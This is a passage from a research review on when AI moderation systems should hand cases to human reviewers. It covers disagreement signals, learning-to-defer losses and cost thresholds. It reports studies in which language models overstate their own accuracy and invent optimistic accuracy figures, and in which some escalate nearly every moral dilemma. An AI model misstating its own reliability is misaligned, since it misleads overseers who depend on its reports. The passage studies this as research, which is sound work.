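One comment in the data reads "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain". The model put the probability that it is toxic at 96%, which gives an uncertainty score of only 0.08, but just 59% of raters agreed. Suppose the model also put the probability of an insult at 60%, an identity attack at 40%, severe toxicity at 20%, obscenity at 10%, and a threat and sexual content at 2% each. The average entropy across these six labels would be 0.57 bits, so a system that ranked comments by average entropy might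 escalate this one, while a system that used the model's confidence about toxicity would not.

Yadav also tested how well each signal reduces weighted error, counting a toxic comment left up as five times as bad as a harmless one removed. A risk–coverage curve shows the weighted error as the system decides a growing share of comments by itself. A smaller area under the curve is better.

| Signal | Finding disputed comments (AUROC) | Reducing cost (area under the curve) |
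|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.46 | 0.504 |
| Spread across sub-questions | 0.75 | 0.542 |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 0.546 |

The spread was the best signal Yadav measured for finding the comments that divided people, and confidence did no better than chance. On cost, however, confidence closed about a third of the gap between random choice and perfect foresight (which scored 0.417), while the spread barely improved on random choice.

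The model fails to find disputed comments because it greatly overstates toxicity. In a random sample of ordinary comments, only 49% of raters, on average, considered a comment toxic when the model rated it at 97%. Its most confident ratings therefore include many comments that divided people almost evenly. Poor calibration may explain part of the failure, and a corrected version of the same score might find more of these comments.

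To reduce cost, the comments worth escalating are those near the point where keeping and removing them are equally costly. Under Yadav's assumptions, missing a toxic comment costs so much that this point falls where about 17% of raters call a comment toxic. Escalating more disputed comments is less useful. If half the raters call a comment toxic, removing it costs about as much in expectation as asking a person, so escalation saves nothing.

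Confidence did well at this by accident. The model overstates toxicity so much that a rating of 50% corresponds to about 24% of raters calling a comment toxic, which is close to 17%. After Yadav corrected the probabilities, escalating the comments nearest 50% did slightly worse than random choice (0.554). Confidence still beat the spread in 12 of 15 weightings of the two kinds of mistake, and did worse only where the weights were closest. A platform could not rely on this advantage with another model, or after an update to the same one.

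These results don't test a panel, because the spread comes from one model's answers to different questions. If the model is certain that a comment is an insult and certain that it is not a threat, the spread is zero even though the answers differ. In the decomposition described earlier, the spread resembles the average of the members' own entropies more than the disagreement between members. Yadav's results are evidence that a model's confidence can fail to match how contested a comment is, but they don't show how well votes from several models would have done on the same comments.

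The choice of sub-questions also mattered a great deal. The spread across the three questions on sarcasm, coded language and targets scored only 0.52. Every set of three drawn from the six questions about kinds of toxicity did better, averaging 0.72, so the difference is not due to the number of questions. The six kinds come from the dataset, whose raters had scored the comments on the same list. This probably makes questions about them unusually good at predicting where those raters would differ.

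Yadav compared the signals for several models on a smaller set of 435 comments. For a general language model, the spread raised the AUROC from 0.58 to 0.66. For Google's Perspective, a specialized toxicity classifier, the spread did worse than confidence alone, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.75. Perspective and some of the other specialized classifiers had seen this collection in training, which makes their results look better than they would on new comments.

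The spread then failed on a second corpus, with an AUROC of 0.52 on 7,599 comments from Measuring Hate Speech, the dataset that Wawer and Chudziak used, although the model still ranked comments well by how hateful they were. Yadav's explanation is that questions about kinds of toxicity do not match the reasons people differ over hate speech. This is plausible and fits the weak result for the questions on sarcasm and coded language. But it means that a platform cannot tell whether its questions suit its own posts until it has paid people to label a sample of those posts. On the same corpus, Wawer and Chudziak's five verdicts reached 0.66 without any sub-questions, though with a different model and a different sample.

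### Escalating ignorance, escalating value conflict

*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) starts from a different problem, in which a language model grades many items in place of human experts and the organization can afford expert labels for only some of them. The experts would disagree with each other on some items, so the model must predict how their labels would divide. A correct prediction of an even split counts as no error.

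Lail's method treats the model's prediction as if it were a certain number of labels, and then adds the real labels collected so far. A small regression estimates how many labels the prediction is worth. The total entropy of the result has two parts:

total entropy = expected disagreement among experts + ignorance about the experts

Suppose there are two possible labels, and the model predicts an even split, with its prediction carrying as much weight as five expert labels. Before any expert labels the item, the total entropy is 1 bit, and 0.13 bits of that come from ignorance. Then ten experts label it and split five to five. The total is still 1 bit, but the part from ignorance has fallen to 0.05. A rule based on total entropy would rank the item just as high as before, although another label would now add very little.

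Lail first checked that the two parts, ignorance and disagreement, can be separated. The model, GPT-5.6-terra, read descriptions of 500 three-sided dice and predicted how often each face would come up. The true odds were known, so Lail could check both estimates against them. Estimated ignorance had a correlation of 0.66 with the model's actual error and 0.08 with the die's real unpredictability. Estimated disagreement had a correlation of 0.45 with that unpredictability and −0.12 with error. The model's stated confidence was useless because it averaged 91 out of 100 for dice that came with no information and 15 for dice with detailed descriptions, where the predictions were almost perfect.

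The test on human judgments used ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 annotators had judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Lail gave the system between zero and ten of these labels per item, let each rule choose a tenth of the items for further labeling, and measured how much closer the predictions came to the actual split among the annotators.

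Ranking by ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, while ranking by total entropy removed 8.2, about the same as choosing items at random (8.3). But sending the items with the fewest labels first removed 14.3, which is statistically indistinguishable from ranking by ignorance. The two methods performed similarly because the regression found the model about equally unreliable on every item, so the items differed mainly in how many labels they had. Lail's planned comparison used a related score, which removed 12.7 units, and its advantage over entropy was inconclusive. The 15.0 figure comes from one of several further comparisons that Lail calls exploratory. The experiment supports ignoring total entropy when some items already have more labels than others, but it doesn't yet show that ranking by ignorance is better than counting labels.

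Lail advises escalating items the model is ignorant about and leaving alone those on which annotators really disagree. Wawer and Chudziak take the opposite approach and, by default, send human reviewers only the splits that look like value conflicts.

Lail's experts supply information, while Wawer and Chudziak's reviewer makes a decision. If 50 moderators have already labeled the post about believers and split 25 to 25, their labels show how moderators see it, and a fifty-first would be wasted. The even split is a reason to send the post to Wawer and Chudziak's reviewer, because someone has to decide whether it stays up and the label count doesn't settle that. By contrast, Lail's method would send the reclaimed slur to an expert if the model's prediction were unreliable and labels were few, even though the case involves no choice between values.

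A platform can do both, with one queue for labels and another for decisions. The two compete only when the platform has a single group of reviewers and a single number for ranking their cases. Total entropy could serve as that number, since it rises with both ignorance and disagreement. But because it combines them, a reviewer can't tell from it what she should contribute or when her work on the case is done.

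Lail's other estimate may even be useful to Wawer and Chudziak. As labels accumulate, ignorance contributes less to the entropy, and what remains is the experts' expected disagreement. This is closer to what is needed for the authority purpose than a raw vote among models. But the platform must buy labels before it can find the cases that need a decision, and the experts may disagree for any of the reasons that annotators do. The disagreements in ChaosNLI are about what a sentence implies, so they are weak evidence of how the estimate would behave when people differ over values.

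### Contested cases on which the models agree

Signals that compare models all miss contested cases on which the models give the same verdict. Research on correlated errors gives some idea of the size of this problem for questions with right answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard (random choice would give 13%) and 60% of the time on the second (random choice would give 33%). Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Buying better models from more vendors therefore doesn't guarantee more independent verdicts.

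Later work also finds that models' errors are correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. The comparison is rough because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong at once. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered multiple-choice questions wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%.

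The Colombian figures are less discouraging for escalation than for voting. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. The majority was wrong on 15.7%, and in about nine out of ten of those cases at least one other model gave the right answer. A system that escalated every question without a unanimous verdict would have caught most of the majority's errors, but it would probably have created a very long queue for reviewers. A threshold that tolerates a few dissenters would miss some of those errors, and a panel of five would be less likely to include a model with the right answer.

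Models can lean the same way even on contested cases, which have no right answer. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on 1,618 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum, rewritten so that the models would not recognize them. For each dilemma, it computed the share of commenters and the share of model verdicts that found the behavior acceptable. The two shares were close when people largely agreed, but in the most divided dilemmas they differed by about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for a panel drawn from ten models of six families. Even the best models often returned one verdict almost every time, usually "acceptable".

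An error of 0.30 can make a contested case look settled. If people divide evenly, an error of that size means about 80% of the panel's verdicts fall on one side. With five models, that is a four-to-one vote, which meets the threshold Wawer and Chudziak use, so the system would decide the dilemma automatically. Requiring unanimity would send more of these cases to human reviewers, but would still miss those where all five models give the same verdict.

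Russo and colleagues also sorted the values that people and models cited in their reasons. Each group's ten most common values accounted for 81.6% of the models' mentions and 35.2% of the people's. Nine of the ten were the same for both, so the models cited what most people care about and left out much of the rest. A system that compares reasons, as the four-state method does, can detect only differences that the models write down. Agreement with people's verdicts does not ensure that models reason from the same values either. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found that the strongest models closely matched the majority's verdicts on ethical questions but gave systematically different moral grounds from the human annotators.

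Part of the problem is how the panel is asked. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on questions on which people have no consensus. The models often chose "neutral" when they answered for themselves and had that option. When they had to compare two written answers, with a tie allowed, neutral verdicts fell by 79 to 96 percentage points on controversial questions and by 34 to 69 on moral dilemmas. The more decisive a judge was, the less its verdicts resembled the division among people. The models dated from 2024 and some were small, but a moderation panel that can answer only "keep" or "remove" has even fewer ways to show that a post is open to dispute. A third option would let it do so, and a unanimous vote for that option would be a reason to escalate.

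When no model dissents, low confidence is a poor substitute signal, because it depends heavily on the model. Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, gave 32 open models dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. Confidence varied more between models than between moral issues. People strongly prefer to save the larger group and are much less decided about whether the car should swerve or stay on course, but most models were about equally confident on both. A confidence threshold set for one model would therefore mean something quite different for another.

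Kwon and colleagues then made the models less confident by randomly switching off a tenth of their attention weights (the numbers that determine which parts of a text influence each other) while the models answered. This moved average preferences closer to those of people in 24 of the 32 models and further away in seven. For Llama 3.1 70B, the distance fell from 0.70 to 0.55. On some issues, such as age and species, the change could make the match worse. These averages cover thousands of dilemmas and measure, for example, how much more often a model spares the young. A model could match them well and still be confident on the dilemmas that divide people, so adding such noise to a panel of models is not a proven way to make them disagree on those dilemmas.

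The length of a model's reasoning may reveal some difficult cases even when every verdict is the same. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) had models and people choose between two posts in a series of moderation dilemmas. On the fifth of pairs that a model reasoned about least, its choice matched the person's 75–95% of the time, depending on the model. On the fifth it reasoned about most, they matched 51–63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Only one person judged each pair, so the drop could mean that people would have disagreed with one another or that the models chose badly. The order of the two posts also affected most of the models' choices, though it should have made no difference.

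## Rules for handing a case to a person

A disagreement signal ranks cases, but a system still needs a rule for which ones go to a person. The simplest rules depend only on how reliable the machine's verdict is. Others compare the machine with the reviewer who would take over. A designer can also let the model choose whether to escalate.

### Selective prediction

A selective predictor consists of a predictor, which gives a verdict on every case, and a selection rule, which determines whether that verdict takes effect, usually by comparing a score with a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises coverage, but it may also raise selective risk, the error rate among the cases the system decides automatically:

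selective risk = wrong automatic verdicts ÷ all automatic verdicts

Suppose a model judges ten posts that each have a right answer. Its fourth, eighth and tenth most confident verdicts are wrong.

| Decided automatically | Coverage | Wrong verdicts | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 3 | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| Top 4 | 40% | 1 | 25% |
| Top 7 | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| Top 8 | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| All 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% |

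The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the risk would average 30% at every level of coverage. If confidence ranked the posts perfectly, the risk would stay at zero until the system had decided seven of them. Over the ten possible cutoffs, this model's risk averages 15%, compared with 6% for a perfect ranking. Because the model made a confident mistake on the fourth post, a platform that tolerates a risk of at most 10% can automate only three posts.

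Measuring selective risk requires a right answer, and for contested cases researchers usually use an annotator's label instead. If 60% of annotators would remove a post, the verdict "remove" will contradict a randomly chosen annotator 40% of the time, however good the model is. A model whose confidence matched the annotators' split would therefore be least confident about the most divided posts, and the rule would escalate those first. But Yadav's test showed that a model can be highly confident about comments that divide people almost evenly.

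Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) tried to correct this in *CROWD-CALIBRATOR* by including annotator disagreement in the rule. Their base model, RoBERTa-large, is far smaller than current language models, so the idea is now more interesting than the scores. They first trained the model on how annotators' labels split on each post instead of on the majority label. Calibration improved slightly, but the model often remained confident about disputed posts. Most posts had only three to five labels, too few to show how a larger group would divide.

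They then estimated the larger group's split separately. For hate speech, they chose annotators who had each labeled more than 2,000 posts, trained a small network to imitate each one, and combined the networks' predictions. The base model gives a verdict if its own probabilities are close to this estimated split and abstains otherwise. For example, if the model puts "hate speech" at 95% and the imitated annotators split 55 to 45, the distance is 0.40 and the model would probably abstain.

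Using distance alone can leave some of the most disputed posts to the model. If the model also gave "hate speech" a probability of 55%, the distance would be zero and no person would review the post. Khurana and colleagues therefore added the entropy of the model's probabilities to the score, which helped in most of their tests.

On posts from the same datasets as the training data, the method did about as well as plain confidence. At 90% accuracy, the model could decide 70% of posts with the method and 69% with plain confidence. The gains were larger on other data. On HateCheck, a set of test posts the model had not trained on, the AUROC for separating right verdicts from wrong ones rose from 0.56 to 0.82. On 312 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, the share the model could decide at 90% accuracy rose from 8% to 36%. But for the unfamiliar hate speech datasets, the researchers reported results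 for whichever group of imitated annotators worked best on each one, so a platform that had to choose the group in advance might do worse.

The researchers count a verdict as correct if it matches the recorded label, although they regard that label as one sample of the group's opinion rather than the truth. Their results therefore show that a rule based on disagreement can reduce mismatches with labels, but not that it sends the right value choices to people.

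### Comparing the model with the reviewer

As Khurana and colleagues point out, a rule that only abstains assumes that whoever takes over will do better. Learning to defer instead estimates how likely the reviewer is to be right. Suppose a model is 70% likely to be right about each of two posts. The reviewer would be right 90% of the time about the first, which is in a dialect she grew up speaking, but only 60% of the time about the second, a joke about a video game she has never heard of. Selective prediction treats the posts alike, but only the one in dialect is worth sending to her.

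Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, express this as one loss for the model and the person together. For a case x with right answer y, let h(x) be the model's verdict and m the person's. Let r(x) be 1 if the system hands the case over and 0 if it doesn't. The loss is the average over all cases of

1[h(x) ≠ y] · 1[r(x) = 0] + 1[m ≠ y] · 1[r(x) = 1]

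where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The system therefore pays for the model's mistakes on the cases it keeps and for the person's mistakes on the cases it hands over. The rule that minimizes this loss is to hand over a case when

P(m = y | x) ≥ the largest P(y = k | x) over the possible answers k

The system defers when the person is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. The designer can add a penalty for deferring to account for the person's time. The person may also have information that the model lacks, and the system then has to learn, using only x, when that information tends to matter.

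Mozannar and Sontag also explain why training the model and the handover rule together can help. In their example, the data contain two groups of cases, and the person is always right about the larger one. A simple model trained alone has to fit both groups and fits neither. When the two are trained together, the rule can send the larger group to the person, so the model only has to fit the smaller one.

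The joint loss is hard to minimize directly because it only counts mistakes. A small change in the model's parameters usually leaves the count unchanged, which gives the training algorithm no direction in which to improve. Researchers therefore minimize a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss, but the rule that minimizes the surrogate may differ from the rule that minimizes the joint loss.

Mozannar and Sontag treat "ask the person" as one more possible answer. For a keep-or-remove decision, the network produces three scores, one each for keep, remove and ask, and converts them into shares q that add up to 1. Every training example adds −log q(right answer) to the loss. If the person was right about that example, it also adds −log q(ask). They proved that this loss is consistent, meaning that minimizing it over all possible functions gives the optimal rule.

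The proof finds the shares at the minimum. Each answer's share is its probability divided by 1 + a, where a is the person's chance of being right, and the share for "ask" is a divided by the same number. Suppose "remove" has a probability of 0.7, "keep" has 0.3, and the person is right with probability 0.8. Dividing all three numbers by 1.8 gives shares of 0.39, 0.17 and 0.44 and keeps their order, so "ask" has the largest share and the system defers. This is the correct result because the person's chance of being right is higher than the probability of "remove".

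This guarantee covers an idealized model that can represent any function. According to Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), research published in 2023 showed that the 2020 loss can fail for the limited families of models used in practice. Even if the family contains a model and handover rule that together make no mistakes, minimizing the loss may not find them. A new class of losses fixed this for a single expert in 2024, and Mao and colleagues extended the fix to several experts. They also treat the case where the model is fixed and training only has to learn the routing, which is more relevant to a platform that rents its language models and cannot retrain them.

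With several reviewers, the optimal rule is still to hand the case to the reviewer most likely to be right about it, provided she is more likely to be right than the model, but training a system to follow this rule is harder. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, show that the natural extension of the 2020 loss gives too much weight to cases on which many reviewers are right. If six of eight reviewers were right about an example, it counts seven times as much as in ordinary training. Such cases tend to be easy, so training concentrates on them and neglects those where the choice between model and reviewer matters.

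One earlier fix credits only one correct reviewer per example, so training lowers the scores of the other correct reviewers. This can keep a rare specialist from being chosen, such as the only reviewer who knows a particular dialect. In a simulation designed to reveal the problem, that method never chose the specialist on cases where other reviewers were also right. Montreuil and colleagues' proposed method chose the specialist 99.4% of the time.

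Their method estimates each reviewer's chance of being right separately and trains the classifier with its own part of the loss. On an image task with 32 simulated reviewers, the combined system was right 91.9% of the time, compared with 90.8% for a classifier alone. One rival method's accuracy fell from 86.0% with eight reviewers to 78.3% with 32. However, because the classifier's part of the loss no longer depends on the reviewers, it does not encourage the specialization in Mozannar and Sontag's example. This should matter less when the model is large enough to learn both groups of cases.

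All of these methods need each reviewer's past verdicts on cases with known answers. Montreuil and colleagues also assume that every reviewer remains available, which a busy moderation team cannot guarantee.

### Predicting which verdicts are wrong

A platform without such records can still estimate the model's side of the comparison. In *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), Bachar, Levi and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Zefr, trained a small model to predict when a language model's moderation verdict would be wrong.

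Bachar and colleagues had a language model answer each moderation question with one digit, meaning "no", "yes", "the evidence is inconclusive" or "the definition is inconclusive". They recorded how the model's probability was spread over the answers, its reported confidence, and whether it gave either inconclusive answer. A regression used these signals to estimate the chance that the verdict was right, and the system escalated the item if the estimate was below a threshold.

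The two inconclusive answers, one for evidence and one for definitions, roughly match the distinction between missing facts and undecided values. Bachar and colleagues would send items with inconclusive evidence to senior reviewers and use those with inconclusive definitions to improve the policy. The post about believers is a case of inconclusive definitions, since the policy leaves open which value takes priority. But the models gave inconclusive answers on fewer than 5% of items in the video dataset, and the researchers did not test whether those were the items people disagreed on.

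On English texts from an OpenAI moderation dataset, the combined signals ranked right verdicts above wrong ones better than any single signal did. For GPT-4o mini the AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.93, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from 0.82 to 0.88. For the larger GPT-4o it barely changed, from 0.90 to 0.91. The numbers of errors caught follow from the reported F1 scores. For GPT-4o mini, on a test set of 900 items with 150 errors, they were:

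| | Best single signal | Combined signals |
|---|---|---|
| Items escalated | 331 | 148 |
| Errors caught | 117 | 105 |
| Correct verdicts escalated | 214 | 43 |

Compared with the best single signal, the combined signals caught 12 fewer errors but sent 183 fewer items to reviewers. Bachar and colleagues also report savings in dollars, but their formula counts the benefit of each caught error twice, first by leaving out the error's cost and again by subtracting that cost from the total. With a cost of 1 for each missed error and 0.64 for each review, the ratio they used, a simpler total is 140 for the combined signals, 245 for the best single signal and 150 for no review. Bachar and colleagues tuned their thresholds to the original formula, so other thresholds might do better. Even so, most of the combined signals' advantage is over a single-signal rule that sent too many items to reviewers.

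Results on 1,500 short videos in 12 languages were mixed. The AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.89 for GPT-4o mini but fell from 0.75 to 0.68 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The Gemini system escalated only 20 videos, compared with 90 for the best single signal, but the test set contained 45 errors, so at least 25 took effect without review. Bachar and colleagues fixed the number of errors in every test set to make the language models comparable, so the savings in a live queue would depend on how often the model is wrong there.

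The researchers also tried asking the language models to reason before answering, but left this step out because it made the models more confident and their confidence less reliable. The nine models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer reasoning models may behave differently.

### Contested cases under an accuracy rule

Bachar and colleagues count every escalated error as corrected. This is reasonable for the reclaimed slur but not for the post about believers, where another reviewer might decide the other way.

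Suppose a share p of informed people would remove that post. A researcher who needs a "right answer" takes the verdict of one of these people, chosen at random. The reviewer is another such person, chosen independently. Both choose "remove" with probability p × p, and both choose "keep" with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), so the reviewer matches the target with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

A model that has learned what most people would decide always gives the majority's verdict, so it matches the target with probability max(p, 1 − p), the majority's share. The reviewer's probability is a weighted average of p and 1 − p, which cannot exceed the larger of the two, so she can do as well as the model but no better.

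| Share who would remove the post | Reviewer matches the target | Model matches the target |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When 60% of people share a verdict, a reviewer has a 0.52 chance of matching another randomly chosen person, and a model that gives the majority verdict has a 0.60 chance, so learning to defer lets the model decide. If people are evenly split, the two chances are equal, and any penalty for using the reviewer's time means the model decides. If the target is the majority's verdict instead of one person's, the gap at 60% agreement widens, because the reviewer matches the target 60% of the time and the model always does.

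The reviewer scores lower because she gives her own view, whereas the model predicts the most common one, and the score rewards prediction. Her lower score doesn't mean that she judges badly. But this scoring is awkward for a platform that wants people to make its value choices. Selective prediction would tend to escalate the post, because the model can match the target only 60% of the time. Learning to defer, trained on the same labels, would leave the post to the model, because a person would match the target even less often.

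The proof depends on the model correctly identifying the more common verdict. If it chooses "keep" when 60% of people would remove the post, it matches the target only 40% of the time, compared with 52% for the reviewer, so the accuracy rule favors the reviewer. This may happen fairly often, since Russo and colleagues found that models' judgments differ most from people's on the most divided dilemmas. But the reviewer does better only because the model is wrong about public opinion, and a small poll would correct that error more reliably than one reviewer's verdict.

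Extra facts can also reverse the comparison, provided that the target labels reflect them. For the reclaimed slur, a reviewer who opens the author's profile may be right nearly every time, while the model has to guess. But if annotators labeled the text without seeing the profile, the reviewer may match their labels less often because she knows more. The accuracy rule would then learn not to send her such cases.

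Deliberation changes which verdict models and reviewers should try to match. Suppose 60% of people would remove a post at first, but only 20% would after hearing the arguments on both sides. If the target is the verdict a randomly chosen person would reach after hearing those arguments, a model that predicts the majority's first reaction would remove the post and match the target 20% of the time. A reviewer who has heard the same arguments would match it with probability 0.2² + 0.8², or 68%. A model that had learned how such discussions end would keep the post and match it 80% of the time. Deliberation therefore makes the reviewer more accurate than the model only if the model cannot predict its outcome.

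If the reviewer is entitled to decide, her verdict settles the case and doesn't have to match anyone else's. A designer can still express this in Mozannar and Sontag's framework, which allows penalties for things other than mistakes, by adding a penalty for deciding such cases automatically. At a split of 60 to 40, the model's expected error is 0.40 and the reviewer's is 0.48, so the rule hands the case over if the penalty is more than 0.08. The gap is widest at 75 to 25, where it is 0.125, so a penalty slightly above that is enough to hand over the case at any split.

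The platform would have to apply the penalty for deciding without a person only to contested cases, or it would also escalate cases that merely look difficult. It therefore needs a separate estimate of which cases are contested, which training on accuracy alone does not provide. Data also cannot determine how large the penalty should be, because that depends on how much the platform cares that a person makes the choice.

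### Letting the model choose

The last approach is to let the model decide when to escalate. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested eight language models on records of human decisions about loan applications, hotel bookings, films and comments on Wikipedia. Each model first predicted what the person in the record had decided. It was then given its prediction and had to either implement it or escalate to a human.

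In most runs, the prompt also stated how accurate a simple prediction would be, for example that 91% of loan applicants with a credit score above 700 had been approved. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju varied this figure to find each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time.

The thresholds ranged from 53% to more than 100%. GPT-5-mini was at 53%, so it usually acted even when the prediction was little better than chance. GPT-5-nano, from the same family, was at 91%. A value above 100%, as for Llama 3.3 70B, comes from extending a fitted line and means that the model would escalate more than half the time even if the prediction were certain to be right. Neither size nor design predicted the threshold, so a platform that replaces one model with another may change its coverage drastically even if it keeps the same prompt.

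The models' estimates of their own accuracy were also wrong. When the prompt contained no accuracy figure, their escalation rates implied an expected accuracy of between 76% and 97%, depending on the model, but their actual averages were between 75% and 80%. This problem was separate from the threshold, since Mixtral 8x7B was both overconfident and very quick to escalate.

Telling models how heavily mistakes are penalized helped some more than others. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju added an instruction that a wrong answer carries four times the penalty of escalating, and scored each choice against the one with the lowest penalty. The instruction raised GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices from 65% to 76%, and to 87% when the model also reasoned for longer. It raised Qwen3.5-9B's share only from 62% to 64%, but to 79% when combined with reasoning.

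Training Qwen3.5-9B to calculate the expected cost step by step brought the score to at least 98%, even on a kind of decision not in the training data. But the model took the accuracy figure from the prompt. Without it, the model made up an optimistic figure and, at the same cost ratio, chose correctly only 48–68% of the time. A moderation prompt will seldom contain a reliable accuracy figure for the post at hand, so the training leaves the hard part, estimating that accuracy, unsolved.

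For moral cases, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used responses to the Moral Machine, a survey in which people chose whom a self-driving car should save. Six models escalated 68% to 100% of these dilemmas. The researchers interpret this as appropriate uncertainty about questions with no objectively correct answer.

Low accuracy could explain most of the escalation of moral dilemmas. The models predicted people's choices correctly only 40–71% of the time, and five of the six had implicit thresholds above 80% on the ordinary tasks, so those five would be expected to escalate most cases at that accuracy, whether the subject was morality or hotel bookings. The exception, Qwen3.5-9B, escalated 68% of the dilemmas even though its accuracy with the extra information (61%) was above its threshold (56%). This is some evidence that moral content itself matters, but it comes from one model. Whatever the cause,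 a model that escalates nearly every dilemma doesn't help a platform find the ones that divide people most.

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) reported an apparently opposite result. Models had to choose which of two patients, who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents, should receive the only available kidney. When flipping a coin was an option, people chose it often and at similar rates across the scenarios, while models rarely chose it. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models but much less often than people.

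Other versions of the experiment each replaced the coin with one of four statements: that both patients deserve the kidney, that neither does, that the patients are too similar, or that the model needs more information. The wording affected some models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but indecision remained rare in every version.

The two studies offered the models very different ways out.

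| | DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju | Dickerson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Predict whom a person chose to save | Choose who receives the kidney |
| Alternative to a verdict | Escalate to a human | Flip a coin, or one of four statements |
| When the model could use it | After giving its prediction | In place of naming a patient |
| Who decides then | A person | Chance, or nobody |
| How often models used it | 68–100% of dilemmas | Rarely |

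Flipping a coin is a decision, since it gives one patient the kidney by chance. A model could reject allocating organs by lottery and still hand the choice to a doctor, but none of the five wordings offered that. "I need more information" comes closest, but it fits a missing fact better than a conflict of values. By contrast, escalating let the model answer first and then pass the responsibility to someone else.

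Both studies tested Llama 3.3 70B. It escalated 98% of the Moral Machine dilemmas when the prompt included the extra information and almost 100% when it didn't. In the kidney study, it never chose the coin at either the lowest or the highest randomness setting. The dilemmas and prompts also differed, so wording may not fully explain the difference. Still, a low rate of indecision in one format is poor evidence of how often the same model would escalate in another.

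Training made models express indecision more often but not much better at choosing when to do so. Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, some of which were to flip a coin. Before training, none of the models ever chose the coin. Afterwards they chose it often, but more than 60% of those choices were on items where the person had not chosen it. They also missed more than 75% of the items where the person had.

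These figures partly reflect the test's design. Each person judged a different set of randomly generated cases, so the models had to match one person's hesitation. Even a perfect estimate of how many people would hesitate would leave many mismatches, as with the reviewer and the randomly chosen annotator. A fairer test would collect many people's answers to each case and check whether the model hesitates more on cases where more people do.

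## Setting the threshold: false alarms and missed cases

Every rule for handing a case to a human reviewer compares a score with a threshold. Moving the threshold reduces either false alarms or missed cases and increases the other, so the right setting depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

### What the mistakes cost

A false alarm takes a reviewer's time and delays the decision. If the platform hides a harmless comment in the meantime, the comment may reappear after the conversation has ended. The reviewer also has to read one more post that may be abusive, which matters for someone who reads such posts all day.

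A missed case mostly harms people outside the platform. An abusive post stays up and hurts the people it targets, or the platform removes a legitimate post and treats its author unfairly. Missing a contested case is a further problem even when nobody can show that the verdict was wrong, because the platform has put one value above another and no person made that choice or has to explain it.

The number of false alarms and missed cases depends on why the platform escalates posts. Suppose reviewers confirm the panel's majority verdict on 90 of 100 escalated posts. If the platform escalates to catch errors, those 90 posts were false alarms. If it escalates to leave value choices to people, the false alarms are the posts that were not contested, perhaps 40 of the 100, whether or not reviewers confirmed the verdict. The missed cases are wrong automatic verdicts for the first purpose and contested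 posts that nobody read for the second.

### The cheapest threshold

The simplest calculation uses two costs, c for a review and w for a wrong automatic verdict. If the verdict has a probability p of being right, deciding automatically costs (1 − p)w on average. Escalating is cheaper when this is more than c, which means when

p < 1 − c/w

If a wrong verdict costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 75%. A verdict that is 70% likely to be right has an expected cost of 1.2 reviews, so the case should go to a person. At 80% the expected cost is 0.8 reviews, so the system should decide. The threshold rises to 90% if an error costs ten reviews and to 98% if it costs fifty, and it falls to 50% if an error costs only two. A well-calibrated model choosing between two verdicts is always at least 50% likely to be right, so at that threshold no case would need a person.

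DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that this is the only threshold that minimizes expected cost if the model's probabilities are accurate. If the model overstates its chance of being right by a fixed amount, the effective threshold falls by the same amount. With w = 4c, a model that overstates its chance by 10 points will act on cases where its real chance is 65%. Each of those decisions costs 1.4c on average, when a review would have cost c.

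They count the person's preference as the right answer, so a review never ends in a mistake. If the reviewer is instead right with probability q, the expected loss from a review is c + (1 − q)w, and the threshold becomes q − c/w. With a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, the threshold drops from 75% to 65%. So a fallible reviewer is a reason to escalate less, at least when the aim is accuracy. For the post about believers, neither p nor q has a clear meaning, because no verdict is the right one.

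### Three actions with unequal costs

A moderation system can leave a toxic comment up or remove a harmless one, and the two errors may carry different penalties. Yadav sets the penalty at 5 for the first error, 1 for the second, and 0.5 for a review. If p is the probability that a comment is toxic, the average penalty is 5p for leaving it up and 1 − p for removing it.

| Probability of toxicity | Leave up | Remove | Review | Cheapest |
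|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.50 | Leave up |
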